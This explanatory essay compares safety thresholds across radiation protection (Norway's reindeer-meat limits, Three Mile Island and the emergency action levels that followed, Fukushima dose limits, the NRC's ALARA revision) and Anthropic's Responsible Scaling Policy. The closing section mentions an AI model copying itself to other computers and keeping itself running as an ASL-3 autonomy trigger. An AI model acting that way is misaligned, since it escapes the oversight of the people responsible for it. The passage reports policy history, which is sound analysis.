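The authorities had always intended to lower the level as the pastures recovered. In 1994, after assessing the cost of the extra countermeasures, they halved it to 3,000 Bq/kg. In 2002 they considered 1,500 Bq/kg and explicitly weighed the cost against the reduction in dose. The change would have reduced the collective dose, which is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, by about 5 person-sieverts. It would have cost more than a million dollars, over twice the benchmark of 100,000 dollars per person-sievert, and they rejected it.

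Herders opposed a further cut in the limit when the authorities discussed one with them in 2008, even though less contamination remained by then. They feared having to start again with fences and clean feed, and one said that a reduction would be practically comparable to "a new Chornobyl". Another worried about what a lower limit would suggest about the meat people had been eating for twenty years.

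Norway abolished its post-Chernobyl caesium limits for food on 1 January 2025. According to Komperød and colleagues, it did so because caesium levels had fallen a long way, few products still exceeded the limits, and a scientific committee had concluded in 2017 that the risk to the general population would stay low even without countermeasures in sheep and reindeer. The advice to stay below 80,000 Bq a year remains. The figure of 3,000 Bq/kg remains only as a condition for compensating herders, in *Forskrift om radioaktivitet i reinkjøtt* (2025), guidance from the national agriculture agency, Landbruksdirektoratet.

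Norway now has limits ready for the next accident. A 2022 regulation contains emergency values, matched to those of the European Union, that take effect only in a crisis. The food safety authority, Mattilsynet, had argued for this arrangement in its *Gjennomgang av radioaktivitetsforvaltningen for mat etter Tsjernobyl-ulykken* (2021). According to the review, when the authority considers limits for contaminants in general, such as mercury and lead, it takes account of what producers can achieve and avoids setting a limit so low that most of the food has to be thrown away. In November 1986 the government had to weigh these considerations when the slaughter season was already under way.

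## Emergency action levels at nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

During a reactor accident, officials may have a few hours to decide whether to evacuate everyone nearby, while officials in Utah and Norway had weeks to argue about what a contamination limit meant. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American regulators made the evacuation decision based on a single number they had misunderstood. Within two years, they built a system of preset triggers that the country's nuclear plants still use.

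### The reading above the stack

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the Unit 2 reactor. The operators did not realise this for more than two hours, although their instruments showed that something was wrong. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, declared a site emergency shortly before 7 a.m. and a general emergency at 7:24. Pennsylvania had no emergency plan that the NRC had endorsed. Communities within five miles had no plans of their own, and the county plans did not cover evacuation in any detail.

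The worst confusion came two days later, on Friday. President Carter's commission on the accident reconstructed that day almost minute by minute, in a narrative reprinted in TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. At 7:10 a.m. James Floyd, the unit's supervisor of operations, began moving radioactive gas from one tank to another because pressure in the first tank was keeping out water needed for the reactor's cooling system. Floyd knew that the pipework leaked and that some gas would escape, but he did not check with anyone first. A helicopter he had requested, hovering 130 feet above the stack that vented the gas, measured 1,000 millirem an hour at 7:56 and 1,200 millirem (12 mSv) an hour at 8:01.

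At NRC headquarters, staff were worried about a different set of tanks, which held waste gas. If these filled, their relief valves would open and radiation would keep escaping. Lake Barrett, a section leader, had helped estimate the release rate the night before. Shortly before 9 a.m. a report arrived that the tanks were full, and senior officials asked Barrett what dose people outside the plant would receive. Barrett did a quick calculation and answered 1,200 millirem an hour at ground level. Within 10 or 15 seconds someone in the room announced that Three Mile Island had reported a reading of 1,200 millirem an hour.

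The match was a coincidence. The waste tanks had not filled, and the gas had come from Floyd's transfer. Nobody in the room knew whether the reading came from inside or outside the site, or from the ground or the air, and nobody checked before acting on it. It made a great difference. American guidance now normally calls for evacuation when people would otherwise receive 1 rem, and someone standing in a field of 1,200 millirem an hour would reach that in

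1 rem ÷ 1.2 rem per hour ≈ 50 minutes.

The helicopter crew measured the gas directly above the stack, before it had dispersed. Evacuation would have been the right advice if Barrett's figure had applied to the ground outside the fence.

Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, had his colleague Harold Collins telephone the state's emergency agency to recommend evacuation. Collins apparently chose the distance, ten miles downwind, by himself. At 9:25 the state agency told Kevin Molloy, who ran emergency preparedness in Dauphin County, to expect an official evacuation order in five minutes. Molloy alerted the fire departments and warned listeners on local radio that an evacuation might be coming. The state's radiation chief, Thomas Gerusky, knew about the reading and thought an evacuation unnecessary, but the governor's telephone lines were busy and he had to go to the office in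 person.

Shortly after 10 a.m. the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told Governor Richard Thornburgh that nobody needed to evacuate, and later that morning he apologised for the staff's mistake. But when Thornburgh mentioned pregnant women and small children, Hendrie said he would move his own family away if it included any, "because we don't know what is going to happen". Shortly after 12:30 the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave the area within five miles of the plant. Many other people left too, and a councilman in nearby Goldsboro estimated that 90% of the town had gone by Saturday evening.

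Hendrie's second piece of advice had a better basis than the staff's first. The core was badly damaged and nobody could predict what would happen next, which justified caution regardless of the helicopter's measurement. But no one had agreed beforehand whether a reactor in that state should trigger an evacuation, or how far the evacuation should extend. The three nearest counties had planned for the 25,000 people living within five miles. On Friday morning the state agency asked for ten-mile plans, and that night for twenty-mile plans, which covered six counties, 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison.

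### Four classes of emergency

In November 1980 the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published joint criteria for emergency plans. The criteria included four classes of emergency, which all American power reactors have used since.

| Class | State of the plant | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | A minor problem that does not threaten the public | Plant staff and outside agencies pay closer attention |
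| Alert | Safety has degraded, or may do so substantially | The operator staffs its emergency centres as a precaution |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will, but doses beyond the site boundary should stay below federal evacuation guides | The full emergency organisation starts work and local authorities prepare to act |
| General emergency | The core is melting or about to, and containment may fail, or doses beyond the boundary may exceed the guides | The operator immediately recommends protective action for the public |

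The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* calls this a graded response, in which the plant's procedures set the actions for each level according to how seriously the condition threatens safety.

The operator assigns the class by checking its emergency action levels. Each plant has its own set because designs differ, and a pressure that indicates a problem in one containment building may be harmless in another. Most operators start from NEI 99-01, a template written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and endorsed by the NRC. They then fill in the gauge readings for their own plant.

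Much of the template concerns three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling circuit, and the containment building. Operators declare an alert when either of the first two is lost or threatened, a site area emergency when any two of the three are lost or threatened, and a general emergency when two are lost and the third is lost or threatened. They can apply these rules without estimating anyone's dose.

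Other levels in the template do use dose. A projected dose of 1 rem at the site boundary triggers a general emergency, 0.1 rem a site area emergency, and 0.01 rem an alert. Evacuation normally begins at 1 rem, so the lower classes give officials a margin to prepare.

### The 15-minute rule

At Three Mile Island, the operators had the important readings for hours before they understood them. Under the NRC's *Appendix E to Part 50*, the company running a plant must now be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its staff have indications that the plant has exceeded an action level. The 15 minutes start when the indications become available, even if no one has understood them yet. The NRC relied on guidance for this deadline until it added it to its regulations with the *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011).

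The regulation forbids operators from treating the 15 minutes as a grace period in which to repair the fault and avoid declaring an emergency. Staff may do urgent safety work before declaring one, but only if the delay does not deprive state and local authorities of the chance to protect people.

After declaring an emergency, the operator must be able to notify state and local governments within 15 minutes. Once those governments decide to warn the public, the alert system should be able to reach essentially everyone within about ten miles in roughly another 15 minutes. If each step, including the declaration, takes its full allowance, people hear a warning about 45 minutes after the first indication, plus however long officials take to decide.

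That last interval has no fixed length. According to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, the company classifies and reports the emergency, and state and local authorities determine what the public should do. Gauge readings therefore lead almost automatically to a recommendation, but an elected official or emergency manager must still decide whether to order it. Governor Thornburgh's testimony shows why officials might want to keep that discretion. He had been told that moving elderly people, intensive-care patients and babies in incubators would itself cause deaths, as would the traffic.

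### From a gauge to evacuation advice

The doses in these recommendations come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which adopted the kind of protective action guide that the Federal Radiation Council introduced for food in 1964. The guides in EPA (2016) cover evacuation, sheltering and temporary relocation as well as food. RadResponder's *Shelter & Evacuation*, a reference for emergency responders, gives a range of 1 to 5 rem (10 to 50 mSv) for evacuation or sheltering in the early phase of an accident.

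The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-72* (1991) told operators that evacuation should normally start at the bottom of the dose range, 1 rem, with sheltering as an alternative in abnormal circumstances, such as a blizzard that made the roads dangerous. The notice also told them to count radiation from the passing plume, the dose people will eventually receive from particles they inhale, and four days of gamma rays from material on the ground.

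In a hypothetical accident, a large pipe breaks at 3:00 a.m. Pressure in the reactor drops, the emergency pumps start, and pressure in the containment building climbs. The cooling circuit now counts as a lost barrier, so the shift manager has until 3:15 to declare an alert and 15 minutes from the declaration to notify the state and counties.

At 3:40 thermometers above the core show that the fuel is overheating, which threatens a second barrier and makes the event a site area emergency. At 4:10 radiation monitors inside the containment building reach a level that means much of the cladding has failed. Under the template, that much radioactive material also counts as a potential loss of containment, because even a modest leak could release a large amount. With two barriers lost and the third threatened, the shift manager must declare a general emergency by 4:25.

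The notification that follows includes a recommendation, commonly to evacuate everyone within two miles of the plant and out to five miles downwind. Meanwhile other staff use the wind and the expected leak rate to project doses. Suppose that for a place seven miles downwind they get 0.4 rem from the plume, 0.5 rem from inhaled particles and 0.6 rem from the ground over four days:

0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.5 rem, or 15 mSv.

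This is above 1 rem, so they extend the recommendation to that area. Nobody outside the plant need have been exposed yet.

In 1979, nobody had contemplated a ten-mile evacuation. The operator must now base its recommendation partly on NRC-approved estimates of how long an evacuation would take. If population growth between censuses lengthens the longest estimated time by 25% or 30 minutes, whichever is less, the operator must redo the estimates.

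### Why triggers do not wait for a dose

A radiation reading in a town shows that the release has already arrived. Evacuating then may put people on the road inside the plume, where a car gives less protection than a house. The NRC therefore requires action levels to be based on conditions inside the plant as well as on radiation monitoring. Its examples include containment pressure and the response of the emergency cooling system. Operators must also have action levels for an armed attack, since every gauge may read normal at first. For the same reason, Japanese authorities ordered the first evacuation around Fukushima in 2011 before the plant's first explosion.

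The emergency action levels adopted after Three Mile Island can cause false alarms. Under them, the accident would have counted as a general emergency, and the plant's operator would probably have recommended evacuating the nearest residents on Wednesday morning. Yet containment held, and the average dose to people living nearby was about 1 millirem, a thousandth of the level at which evacuation normally begins. The evacuation would have been unnecessary given the doses people actually received, but sensible given what anyone could have known that morning. The system's designers accepted unnecessary evacuations to avoid having people still at home when containment fails.

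Once radioactive material is on the ground, measurements become much more useful, and emergency managers can use the dose rates and food concentrations that planners calculated from the dose criteria. *Emergency exposure situations IAEA safety standards and guidance* calls these values operational intervention levels. The IAEA's *Operational Intervention Levels for Reactor Emergencies and Methodology for Their Derivation* (2017) covers those for reactors.

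The principle is to work backwards from the dose. The IAEA's 100 mSv criterion for urgent action covers seven days, or 168 hours. If the dose rate stayed constant and people spent the whole week outdoors, they would reach 100 mSv at

100 mSv ÷ 168 hours ≈ 0.6 mSv per hour.

People spend much of the time indoors and short-lived radioactive substances decay, so the initial reading can be somewhat higher before the week's total reaches 100 mSv. Breathing in contaminated dust adds to the dose, so it lowers the reading needed to reach that total. The IAEA's default level for evacuation is 1 mSv an hour, measured one metre above the ground.

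The trigger specifies the height at which the dose rate must be measured. The 12 mSv an hour recorded at Three Mile Island was twelve times the trigger value, but a monitoring team following the procedure could not have used it, because the reading came from mid-air over a stack. Staff at NRC headquarters had the number but did not know where it had been measured, and they had no agreed level to compare it with.

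The American and international evacuation doses also differ. EPA's usual starting point is 10 mSv over four days, while the IAEA's is 100 mSv over a slightly longer period. The two organisations largely agree on the science of radiation risk, but they differ on how much disruption is worth accepting to avoid a given dose, as the Federal Radiation Council and Utah's officials did over milk.

### Declarations and drills

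No American plant declared a general emergency in the four decades after Three Mile Island. Most declarations have been unusual events, and site area emergencies have been rare. The Vogtle plant in Georgia declared a site area emergency in March 1990, after a truck backed into a power line support and a reactor's safety systems lost electricity. Nine Mile Point in New York declared one in August 1991, when an electrical fault disabled control room alarms. Three Mile Island declared one in February 1993, after an intruder drove a car through the gate and into a turbine building.

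None of the three cases exposed the public to a significant release, and the plant recovered each time. A system triggered only by radiation outside the fence would have missed all of them. They support the claim that operators will declare an emergency before anyone is harmed. They provide little evidence about whether the last step works, since no American governor has had to act on a general emergency under the four-class scheme.

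Plants practise their emergency response in a major exercise with state and local governments every two years. NRC inspectors observe the operator, while FEMA evaluates the response off site. Under the oversight programme that the NRC introduced in 2000, each plant reported the share of its classifications, notifications and protective recommendations that staff made correctly and on time. The share covered both drills and real events over two years. Inspectors paid closer attention to plants that fell below 90%.

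Drills are a demanding check on whether staff apply the action levels as written. They are weaker evidence that the levels themselves are right, because the people who write a drill usually treat the plant's action levels as the correct answers, so a trigger set too high could go undetected in every drill. Recognising an emergency in a drill, when everyone expects one, also differs from recognising one at four in the morning, when a gauge might simply be faulty.

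### Who approves a change

A plant operator must agree on its first action levels with state and local governments and get the NRC's approval. It must also review the levels with those governments every year. To replace its whole scheme later, it must apply to amend its operating licence and get the NRC's approval before using the new one.

An operator may make a smaller change, such as altering an individual action level, without prior approval if its own analysis shows that the change will not make the emergency plan less effective. It must keep that analysis and report the change, and inspectors can challenge it. If the change would make the plan less effective, the operator needs approval first. An operator could still persuade itself that a change does not need approval, but the regulator can review its written reasoning and penalise it.

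The federal dose guides have changed more slowly than the limits in Norway. EPA's *PAG Manual* (2017) replaced editions from 1992, 2013 and 2016, and the range for early evacuation or sheltering remained 1 to 5 rem. Operators cannot change that range, and they would have to explain any plant action levels that no longer matched it.

The NRC is revising the planning rules around the triggers. In 2026 it proposed letting reactors of every type use performance-based emergency planning, which it had already allowed for small and novel reactors. Operators that chose this option would demonstrate through drills and exercises that they can classify an emergency, report it and recommend protection, instead of meeting many of the detailed planning requirements written after 1979. The proposal would rely more on exercises, so inspectors would need to be confident that a good score in a drill predicts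 good decisions in an accident.

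## Worker dose limits at Fukushima and in the United States

Well before 2011, Japan had set a dose limit of 100 mSv per emergency for workers responding to a nuclear plant emergency. On 14 March 2011, with three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi out of control, the government raised the limit to 250 mSv. It restored the 100 mSv limit that December, then adopted 250 mSv again in 2016 as a permanent rule for severe accidents. The United States began reviewing its own radiation rules in May 2025 because of a presidential order. Its main dose limits will probably remain, and the dispute is over what employers must do when doses are below or above them.

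### The increase to 250 mSv

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March cut off the power that kept the reactors cool. By the afternoon of 14 March, hydrogen explosions had wrecked two of the reactor buildings, and crews had to work in strong radiation to get water to the fuel. That day the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, which regulates workplace safety in Japan, raised the dose limit for workers. It used a ministerial ordinance, which needs no vote in parliament, and the higher limit applied only to this accident. The Radiation Council, an expert body under the education ministry, endorsed the new figure.

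The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare explained the increase that autumn in its *Overview of the outline of the draft Ministerial Ordinance for partial revision*. It considered the increase unavoidable if workers were to keep the disaster from escalating, and it also wanted to reassure the public. It chose 250 mSv because this was half the dose of about 500 mSv that ICRP advised not exceeding in an emergency except to save lives, and because there was no clear evidence of acute symptoms below 250 mSv.

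The second ground covers radiation sickness but not cancer. At ICRP's rate of 5% per sievert, a worker who reached the new limit would have an added lifetime chance of fatal cancer of

0.25 Sv × 5% per Sv = 1.25%, or 1 in 80.

At the old limit, the chance was 1 in 200. The ICRP halves the rate for slow exposure, and that halving is included here, so the chance might be nearer 1 in 40 for someone who received the whole 250 mSv within a few days. Many people would accept those odds to prevent a much larger release, but the workers bore the risk and most of the benefit went to people elsewhere.

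### The workers who exceeded the limits

The IAEA later counted about 23,000 emergency workers at the plant. Of these, 174 received more than 100 mSv and six received more than 250 mSv. The highest dose was about 679 mSv, above the international figure the ministry had used for comparison.

All six were employees of the plant's owner, TEPCO, and most of their dose came from radioactive iodine that they inhaled during the first days. A dosimeter worn on the chest measures only radiation from outside the body, so it missed the iodine. TEPCO discovered the internal doses weeks later, when it scanned the workers' bodies, so neither the 100 mSv nor the 250 mSv limit affected their work while they were being exposed. TEPCO was also short of dosimeters because the tsunami had ruined most of them, and for the rest of March whole teams sometimes shared one.

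The increase mattered more for the other 168, who could legally go on working after passing 100 mSv.

### Back to 100 mSv

The ministry withdrew the higher limit in stages. From 1 November 2011, the 100 mSv limit applied to newly arrived workers unless they were doing certain urgent jobs, such as restoring lost cooling or stopping a leak of contaminated water, in places where the dose rate could exceed 0.1 mSv an hour. At that rate a worker would reach 100 mSv in 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

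The 250 mSv limit still applied to people already doing emergency work. They included the supervisors from TEPCO and the plant's manufacturers who directed the work and controlled everyone else's exposure. By the end of August, 137 of these workers had passed 100 mSv. The ministry feared that a sudden return to the old 100 mSv limit would force most of the supervisors to leave at once and interrupt the work.

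On 16 December the government announced that the reactors had reached cold shutdown, and the ministry abolished the exemption the same day. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's press release *Publication and enforcement of the Ministerial Ordinance for abolishment of exemption* (2011), ordinary work at the site returned to the normal limits of 50 mSv a year and 100 mSv over five years. Work to maintain cooling or contain radioactive material came under the old emergency limit of 100 mSv. About 50 TEPCO employees kept the 250 mSv limit until 30 April 2012, because they had already passed 100 mSv and nobody else had the expertise to replace them.

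The higher limit lasted nine months for most purposes, and the ministry tied its end to the condition of the reactors. Norway, by comparison, did not begin lowering its emergency limit for reindeer meat until 1994.

### A permanent limit, with conditions

Returning to 100 mSv restored the limit that Japan had found unworkable in March 2011, and in 2015 the government reconsidered it. *Re-establishment of post-accident procedures for setting emergency dose limits* (2019) describes many problems with how the ministry had set and applied the 2011 limit. It concludes that science alone cannot determine the limit and that a government has to build public agreement on it. It also points out that leading countries use widely different emergency limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, normally holds emergency workers to 50 mSv, but allows 100 mSv to protect critical infrastructure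 and 250 mSv to save lives or protect large populations.

Since April 2016 Japan has had two emergency dose limits for workers. The 100 mSv limit still covers lesser emergencies, and a 250 mSv limit applies in a severe nuclear accident without a new ordinance. Only members of the plant's emergency organisation who have been trained and have agreed in writing to take part, both before any accident, may work under the higher limit.

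A worker who received more than 100 mSv at Fukushima had used up the ordinary five-year allowance, and the next five-year period did not begin until April 2016. From then on, employers were to keep each such worker's lifetime dose, including the emergency dose, below 1 Sv, the same total that underlies ICRP's ordinary limit.

The lifetime cap is less strict than it may seem. A worker who received the full 250 mSv in an emergency has 750 mSv left, and

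750 mSv ÷ 20 mSv a year = 37.5 years.

Most such workers could therefore return to ordinary radiation work at the maximum average dose and retire before reaching the cap. The cap would restrict very young workers and those with doses like the 679 mSv at Fukushima. A worker with that dose would have 321 mSv left, or 16 years at 20 mSv a year.

Medical care was another condition. A panel of doctors and radiation specialists worked out the details in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Expert Meeting on the Long-term Healthcare etc. of Workers* (2015). Employers must offer yearly cataract examinations to Fukushima emergency workers who received more than 50 mSv, and yearly cancer screening and thyroid examinations to those who received more than 100 mSv. The state helps pay for examinations of people who have since left radiation work, and keeps a database of every emergency worker's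 doses and test results. For future accidents, the panel called for a doctor to see anyone who quickly exceeds the normal limits, and for repeated blood counts over several days for anyone above roughly 300 to 400 mSv. During the accident in March 2011, TEPCO could not find enough doctors and nurses for the site by itself, and the ministry had to send doctors.

### Whether to raise a limit during an accident

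The case for a high emergency limit is that a low one stops necessary work. If the ministry had enforced 100 mSv throughout 2011, TEPCO would have had to withdraw many of its most experienced workers while the reactors still needed constant attention. Their replacements would have known the plant less well and probably taken longer over each job, which could have raised the workforce's total dose. If the work had failed, many more people would have received a dose. A limit that everyone expects the government to raise in an accident also gives workers little protection, because they learn what dose they will be asked to accept only once they are on site.

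However, a government that raises a limit during a crisis appears to be adjusting the limit to fit the doses. Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety specialist at the University of Tokyo who had been advising the prime minister, made this complaint when he resigned at the end of April 2011. In January, two months before the accident, a committee of the Radiation Council had recommended that Japan adopt ICRP's emergency values of 500 mSv or 1 Sv. When ministers asked about 250 mSv in March, the council endorsed that instead, and by April officials were discussing 500 mSv after all. Kosako compared the process to whack-a-mole.

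The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about the size of the limit and the second is about when a government sets it. In January 2011, Japan had expert advice that its limit was too low for a severe accident. If it had acted on that advice, it could have explained the risk to workers and asked for their consent in advance, which is more or less what it did in 2016. The higher standing limit carries a danger, because an employer may come to treat 250 mSv as an allowance to use up. Restricting the limit to severe accidents and trained volunteers is a reasonable response, although no accident has yet tested it.

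### From 1 to 20 mSv for the public

The dose standard for residents changed in a similar way. The public dose limit in normal times is 1 mSv a year, but by April 2011 people in parts of Fukushima prefecture were on course to receive many times that. On 22 April the government told people outside the original 20-kilometre evacuation zone to leave if they would otherwise receive 20 mSv or more in the first year. The order covered the village of Iitate, most of which lay 30 to 45 kilometres from the plant. By then its residents had spent more than five weeks in the contaminated area.

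The 20 mSv figure was a reference level, set cautiously at the bottom of the ICRP's range for emergencies. Most people had never heard of reference levels, but they knew that the limit had been 1 mSv and that the government now seemed to be allowing twenty times as much.

Schools caused the most anger. On 19 April the education ministry had announced that children could use school grounds normally if the dose rate was below 3.8 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) an hour. It had worked backwards from 20 mSv a year, assuming that a child spends eight hours a day outdoors and sixteen in a wooden building that lets in 40% of the radiation:

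3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 mSv.

The assumptions were cautious, because few children spend eight hours outdoors every day and the radiation was declining. But parents could see that the education ministry was applying to small children the same yearly figure that limits a nuclear worker's average dose. When Kosako resigned, he said he could not accept that figure for children. At the end of May the ministry said it would aim for 1 mSv a year at school and help pay to remove contaminated soil.

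The government later used 20 mSv as a condition for letting people return, and made 1 mSv a year its long-term goal. Officials could therefore tell residents that 20 mSv was low enough to go home while crews were still cleaning up to reach 1 mSv. Radiation specialists see no contradiction, since a reference level is supposed to fall as an accident recedes. Many evacuees took 1 mSv to be the boundary between safe and unsafe, and by that standard the government was asking them to return to an unsafe place.

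### The harm from evacuation

The evacuation caused harm that dose figures do not measure. Around 160,000 people left their homes. More than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the hurried evacuation of the 20-kilometre zone, some after hours on buses without medical care. Fukushima prefecture has since recorded more than 2,300 disaster-related deaths, a category that covers causes such as exhaustion, interrupted treatment and suicide, but not drowning or injury on the day. Some of these people had fled the tsunami rather than the radiation, so the total overstates the deaths caused by the nuclear evacuation. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no health effects among residents that it could attribute to radiation from the accident.

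The evacuation reduced people's doses, so the absence of such effects does not prove that it was pointless. The UN committee estimated that it spared adults from the evacuated towns up to about 50 mSv. At 5% per sievert, that dose would add a 1 in 400 chance of fatal cancer. Avoiding that risk may justify a difficult move for a young family. But an 85-year-old in a nursing home could easily die from the journey and would gain almost nothing from it, because radiation-induced cancers usually take years to develop.

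Murakami and colleagues compared the risks of evacuation and radiation for nursing homes near the plant in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* (2015). They estimated that the rushed evacuation reduced the life expectancy of residents and staff more than a dose of 100 mSv would have, while a carefully prepared move would have reduced it very little. In Iitate, the authorities let one nursing home stay open inside the evacuated area, with staff commuting to it.

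Most of the early deaths followed evacuation orders that the government gave in the first days because of the state of the reactors, weeks before it adopted the 20 mSv criterion. A higher reference level would therefore not have prevented these deaths, but better plans for moving sick people or sheltering them in place might have.

### The American review

US limits are older than Japan's and in one respect looser. A US radiation worker may receive 50 mSv every year, with no lower five-year average, and a member of the public may receive 1 mSv. The rules date largely from 1991, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted most of ICRP's 1977 recommendations. ICRP had already recommended a lower five-year average of 20 mSv a year in 1990. According to the NRC's proposed rule of July 2026, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC chose the worker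 limit so that the risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in industries without radiation.

Few American workers come near the 50 mSv limit, partly because plants must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). If a plant can cheaply cut a worker's dose from 4 mSv to 2 mSv, it should do so.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The order aimed to speed up nuclear construction and raise capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An early NRC draft went further than the eventual proposal. *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard* (Camacho, 2026)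 reported in March that the draft would have loosened some dose limits, citing three people familiar with it.

The version the NRC published on 15 July 2026 would keep the linear model and the main limits but change much of the surrounding regulation.

| | Rule now | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Doses below the limits | Employers keep them as low as reasonably achievable | A graded approach, with more protection required as doses near the limits |
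| Yearly limits for workers | 50 mSv for the whole body | Same figure, but employers could plan for a worker to exceed certain yearly limits if the total over several years stays under a cap |
| Yearly limit for the public | 1 mSv | Same figure, with variances case by case |
| Unplanned doses above a yearly limit | The employer reports them | A five-year dose assessment replaces the current reporting criteria |

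The steps in the graded approach would apply at fixed doses. The American Institute of Physics reports that employers would have to monitor workers' doses above 5 mSv a year. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a cost-benefit test that would apply from 0.25 mSv a year, and considers the package the most significant revision since 1991. The NRC also wants to replace the phrases "well within" and "small fraction of" with 100 mSv in its guidance on accident calculations.

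By early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal. The order had given the NRC until 23 November, and in March officials were confident of meeting that date (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). Comments closed on 31 August. On 1 September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's schedule, listed 17 February 2027 for the final rule. In October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The change lets applicants for reactor licences use test data from government demonstration projects (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

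### Supporters and opponents

NRC chairman Ho Nieh, the proposal's most prominent defender, says the agency is "just removing the ambiguity" and that the standards for workers and the public will stay the same (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, Associated Press). He expects little to change at existing large plants, but thinks companies designing small reactors could move faster if they knew exactly what protection the NRC would require. The NRC objects to ALARA because "reasonably" leaves too much to judgement, so inspectors may enforce it inconsistently and employers may spend money reducing doses that are already very small.

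The dispute over the linear model is also part of the review. AIP reported that at an NRC meeting in July 2025, some speakers called the model inappropriate for low doses, while others said recent research still supports it.

Diana DeGette, a senior House Democrat on health policy, called the removal of ALARA reckless. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind the linear model and then dropped the principle that follows from it. Many environmental and labour groups urged people to comment, and the NRC received more than 2,300 comments, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NRC Chair stands by proposed radiation protection standard changes*. Some of those groups said the rule would raise the exposure limits themselves.

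That last claim is wrong about the headline figures of 50 mSv and 1 mSv. But Nieh's assurance is incomplete. Letting an employer plan to exceed a yearly limit weakens it even if the number stays the same, and the proposal also eases the consequences of exceeding a limit by accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists also has a fair point about consistency. If every increase in dose adds some risk, there is reason to reduce doses below the limit, and the NRC needs to show that its graded steps will do that about as well as ALARA did.

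Whether doses will rise depends on employers. They could keep their present programmes but would not have to, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. Pappas warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses, partly because the proposal also changes the thresholds for plants' radioactive releases into air and water.

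The NRC's own figures give a sense of how small an increase would matter. It expects the rule to save industry about $9.5 million a year and regulators about $0.9 million, not counting benefits that it could not quantify. AIP reports that the proposal uses $5,200 as an example of what it is worth spending to avoid one person-rem (0.01 person-sieverts) of collective dose. That is about five times the benchmark Norway used when it considered a lower limit for reindeer meat in 2002. At that value, the savings are worth

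$10.5 million ÷ $5,200 ≈ 2,000 person-rem, or 20 person-sieverts a year.

If 100,000 workers each received an extra 0.2 mSv a year, the added dose would cancel out the savings.

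## Anthropic's capability thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first capability thresholds in September 2023 and has revised the policy containing them eight times since. In May 2025 it could not rule out that a new model had reached its weapons threshold, so it applied the safeguards it had promised. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready. In November 2026 it determined that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Anthropic can replace its thresholds with only its own board's approval, whereas an American reactor operator needs the NRC's approval to replace its emergency action levels.

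### The policy of 2023

The Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its chatbots of the time at ASL-2 because the dangerous information they could supply was either unreliable or no more than a search engine would find. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also reach ASL-3 if it showed some ability to act on its own, such as copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running there. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it had a better idea of what such models would be like.

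Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm without measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. It repeated the promise at the start of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If a model reached ASL-3 before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would have to delay the model's release and might have to pause training.

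In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would make its own teams finish safeguards before launching a model, and that competitors might copy the policy. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It expected the highest levels to require work that no company could do alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time models reached those levels.

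The first policy also required Anthropic to evaluate its models at least every three months and to leave a sixfold buffer, measured in training computation, between a model that passed its tests and one that would be dangerous. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It changed the autonomy tests without amending the policy, and in one field it had no test designed to establish the buffer. Version 2.0, issued in October 2024, changed the rules to match what staff had done in three of the four cases. It lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure because evaluation science could not support a precise number.

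Version 2.0 also removed autonomy as a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive, at the level first described, would not justify them, so reaching that level now only prompted more testing. The new version added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Staff no longer had to run tests chosen in advance and instead had to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This made the judgement more flexible but gave outsiders less to check it against.

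### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

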